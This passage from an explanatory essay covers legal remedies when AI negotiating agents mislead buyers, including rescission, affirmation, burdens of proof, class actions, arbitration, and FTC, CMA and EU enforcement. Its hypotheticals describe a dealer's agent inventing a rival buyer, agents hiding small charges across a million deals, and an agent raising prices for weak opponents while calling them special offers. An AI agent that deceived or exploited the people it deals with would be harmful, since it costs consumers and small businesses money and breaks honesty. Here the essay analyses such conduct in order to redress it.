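Suppose the bakery rescinds after six months because the dealer's agent had invented a rival buyer. If a fair rent for the oven is $100 a month, the dealer refunds $12,900. A new oven costs $10,000, which leaves the bakery with $2,900. If the bakery also loses three days of baking during the changeover, at $600 a day, it has $1,100 left before legal fees.

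Many victims would rather keep what they bought, but on fair terms. The High Court of Australia allowed something close to this in Vadasz v Pioneer Concrete (1995). A supplier had misled a company director into guaranteeing the company's past debts as well as its future ones. The court released him from the past debts but held him to the future ones, which he had been willing to guarantee. England's Court of Appeal took the opposite view the same year in TSB Bank v Camfield. A wife believed she was risking only £15,000, and the court set aside the bank's whole charge over her home instead of enforcing it up to that sum.

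An Australian judge might therefore ask what the bakery would have agreed to without the trick, and rerunning the negotiation without it could help answer that. But the court in Vadasz didn't have to invent a price.

### When it is too late to undo a deal

A victim who knows the facts and still keeps to the contract has affirmed it and can't rescind later. Automatic payments can look like affirmation. If the owner reads the audit in March and the bakery's software keeps paying for the service plan until June, the dealer can argue that the bakery chose to continue. The owner should stop the payments, or at least tell the dealer in writing that the bakery objects.

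Delay can also defeat a claim before the victim knows anything is wrong. In Leaf v International Galleries (1950), a gallery sold an English buyer a painting that it honestly but wrongly said was by Constable. The buyer discovered the error five years later and complained at once, but the Court of Appeal held that he was too late. Judges give victims of fraud more time. Users of negotiating agents could miss out on that extra time, because a false statement that nobody at the dealership planned or knew about may count as innocent, and an audit five years after the sale might then come too late.

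Goods may also have passed to someone else. Suppose the bakery gave the dealer an old dough mixer in part exchange, and the dealer sold it to a café. If the café paid for the mixer in good faith before the bakery rescinded, the café normally keeps it, and the bakery can claim only its value from the dealer. If the original contract was void, the dealer never owned the mixer and generally couldn't pass on ownership.

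Some businesses have exploited people by transferring contracts to other companies. *Sliding Scales of Justice?* recounts that California adopted section 1670.5 in 1979 as part of a bill against a door-to-door sales scheme. Salesmen persuaded vulnerable homeowners to buy overpriced goods on credit secured by their homes. When an owner fell behind, the seller passed the contract to another company, which foreclosed with little notice and bought the house cheaply at auction. The bill restricted contracts that allowed these transfers.

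### Chains of automated deals

Negotiating agents can create a long chain of contracts overnight. When the oven sale closes, the dealer's software might order a replacement from the manufacturer, whose software then orders steel. The bakery's agent might hire an electrician and sell the old oven. Each of these is a separate contract, so undoing the oven sale doesn't release anyone from the others. The dealer would get its oven back but still have to pay for the replacement.

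This is one reason Mance, dissenting in Quoine, would have reversed the trades only if nobody else suffered. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract because the exchange had no right to reverse the trades on its own. A marketplace that wants to reverse bad deals needs rules allowing it to do so before anyone trades.

Stock exchanges have rules for cancelling trades at extreme prices. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The exchanges and their regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from those just before the fall. A marketplace for agents could also cancel extreme deals within a few hours, or hold the money in escrow for a day. Neither rule would by itself undo the sale of an oven at 35% above the market price, but a day's delay would give the owner time to read the exit clause.

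### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. *Ramirez* confirms that the party resisting a contract must prove that the contract is unconscionable, so in California the bakery starts with the burden of proof.

Cheong and Zou explain that under Amadio and BOM v BOK, the burden of proof moves to the dealer once the bakery shows that it had a special disadvantage or infirmity and that the dealer exploited it. Suppose the dealer's agent claimed that another buyer was coming, and the dealer has since lost its calendar. In an ordinary misrepresentation claim, the bakery has to prove that no such buyer existed, and it may not have enough evidence without the calendar. Once the burden has moved, missing records hurt the dealer instead. But the bakery will rarely be able to shift the burden, because a weak agent alone probably isn't a special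 disadvantage.

Some statutes put part of the burden of proof on the business from the start. Australia's rules on unfair terms protect consumers and small businesses that sign standard contracts. If the bakery alleges that the service plan is a standard contract, the dealer must prove that it isn't. The dealer must also prove that it reasonably needed the fee to protect a legitimate interest, which would be difficult when the fee is three times its loss. A court can't use these rules to review the main price if the seller disclosed it clearly. Under the European Union's 1993 directive, a seller who claims that a consumer individually negotiated a standard term must prove it, so the seller would need the agents' log.

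### Four dollars, a million times

Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. If one in four claims succeeds, as Boliek's count suggests, a chance to defeat an $1,800 fee is worth about $450, enough for perhaps an hour or two of a lawyer's time. Many deals between agents will involve much less money.

A person who cares only about money will sue if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of winning, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of suing, including the person's time. Suppose a marketplace's agents slip an unexplained $4 charge into a million deals. The marketplace takes $4 million. But even a user who is certain to win gains nothing by suing unless the whole case costs less than $4. If a claim takes half a day, a million people can each sensibly decide to do nothing.

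A large total loss to buyers doesn't prove that anyone did wrong. In Project Deal, having the weaker model cost buyers an average of $2.45 per item, which would come to $2.45 million over a million purchases. If the agents bargained honestly, the loss still comes from hard bargaining, unlike a charge that the marketplace concealed.

### Class actions and arbitration clauses

In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. If the case over the $4 charge costs $1.2 million and covers a million users, that is $1.20 per user. American courts generally allow a class action for damages only if the questions the users share outweigh those particular to each. A million identical hidden charges should pass that test, but a million negotiated prices probably wouldn't, because each was reached in a different conversation.

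Winning doesn't ensure that users get paid. A 2019 study by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found a median claim rate of 9% in class settlements that required people to submit a claim. Agents could raise that rate by spotting settlements and filling in the forms for their users.

Arbitration clauses often block class actions. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), a couple complained about $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. The US Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule against such clauses, so each customer had to arbitrate alone. Two years later, in American Express v. Italian Colors, merchants needed an expert report costing at least several hundred thousand dollars to prove an antitrust claim. No merchant could recover more than $38,549, but the court still enforced the contract's ban on class proceedings. A bakery that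 needed hundreds of replays to prove its loss could face the same problem on a smaller scale.

Customers have partly solved this problem by filing thousands of individual claims together. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate separately with 5,010 couriers, at a cost of about $9.5 million in filing fees. AI could make this tactic more common by making each claim cheaper to prepare. Companies have responded with rules that require such claims to be handled one batch at a time.

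Australian law is less favourable to these clauses. In Karpik v Carnival (2023), which arose from a COVID-19 outbreak on a cruise ship, the High Court held that a term stopping passengers from joining a class action was unfair and therefore void.

Lawyers have begun to challenge automated pricing through class actions. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) describes a growing number of these suits over the use of consumers' data to set prices. But they mostly concern prices that a seller presents to people, and a price that two agents negotiated would be harder to challenge for a whole class.

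### Regulators that don't need a complaint

A regulator can act on the combined losses of many people who would each ignore their own. Australia's competition regulator can challenge a system of conduct without naming a victim and, according to Cheong and Zou, without proving that anyone lost money. It can also ask a court to order refunds for people who never joined the case.

Under an EU directive that has applied since 2023, approved consumer organisations can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without having to prove loss, intention or negligence. They can also seek compensation for consumers. National authorities in EU countries can make test purchases under a false identity. An authority could therefore send a weak agent and a strong one to the same seller and compare how the seller's agent treated them. Unlike a private auditor, it would not need the seller's permission.

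Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a business is as responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The business should test the agent, monitor it, and act quickly if it misleads customers. A business that breaks consumer law may have to compensate customers, and the CMA can now fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) confirms that these powers cover the conduct of AI agents.

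In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the $4 charge could qualify.

In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on personalised pricing, which means using personal data to estimate what someone will pay. A negotiating agent might set prices this way. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it has no power to ban the practice in all circumstances, but that businesses may break the law if they don't tell consumers how they use the data. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* gives the example of a customer who thinks a price includes a discount when the seller has raised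 it because the customer seems unlikely to compare prices. A dealer's agent that recognised a weak opponent, raised its price and called it a special offer would be doing much the same thing.

In October the FTC ordered nine large airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to hand over information about personalised pricing. It didn't need a customer complaint to do this. A similar order to companies that run sales agents could uncover internal reports like the one showing that buyers with cheap agents nearly always accept the exit fee.

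Getting money back is harder. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FTC couldn't obtain refunds under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which had been its main way of getting them. Its other routes are slower and narrower. Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026) lists a bipartisan push to restore the power among the developments to watch.

PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports lawyers' advice that an AI supplier and its business customers can agree by contract who will bear the blame, but that the contract doesn't bind consumers or regulators. Since January 2026, a California statute has stopped defendants who built, altered or deployed an AI system from blaming the harm on the system itself. The supplier may be a defendant too. A court let discrimination claims proceed against the software company Workday on the theory that its screening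 tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it.

The same lawyers said in June 2026 that disputes between a consumer's agent and a business's agent had not yet fully emerged. The examples in the CMA's guidance reflect this, as they involve agents that handle refunds, marketing, customer questions and deal comparisons for people. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a CMA research paper, considers it likely to be unlawful for an agent to mislead or pressure consumers in ways that harm their economic interests. If a seller's agent deceives only the consumer's agent, the CMA would have to show that this affected the consumer's own decision, even if the consumer had delegated that decision entirely.
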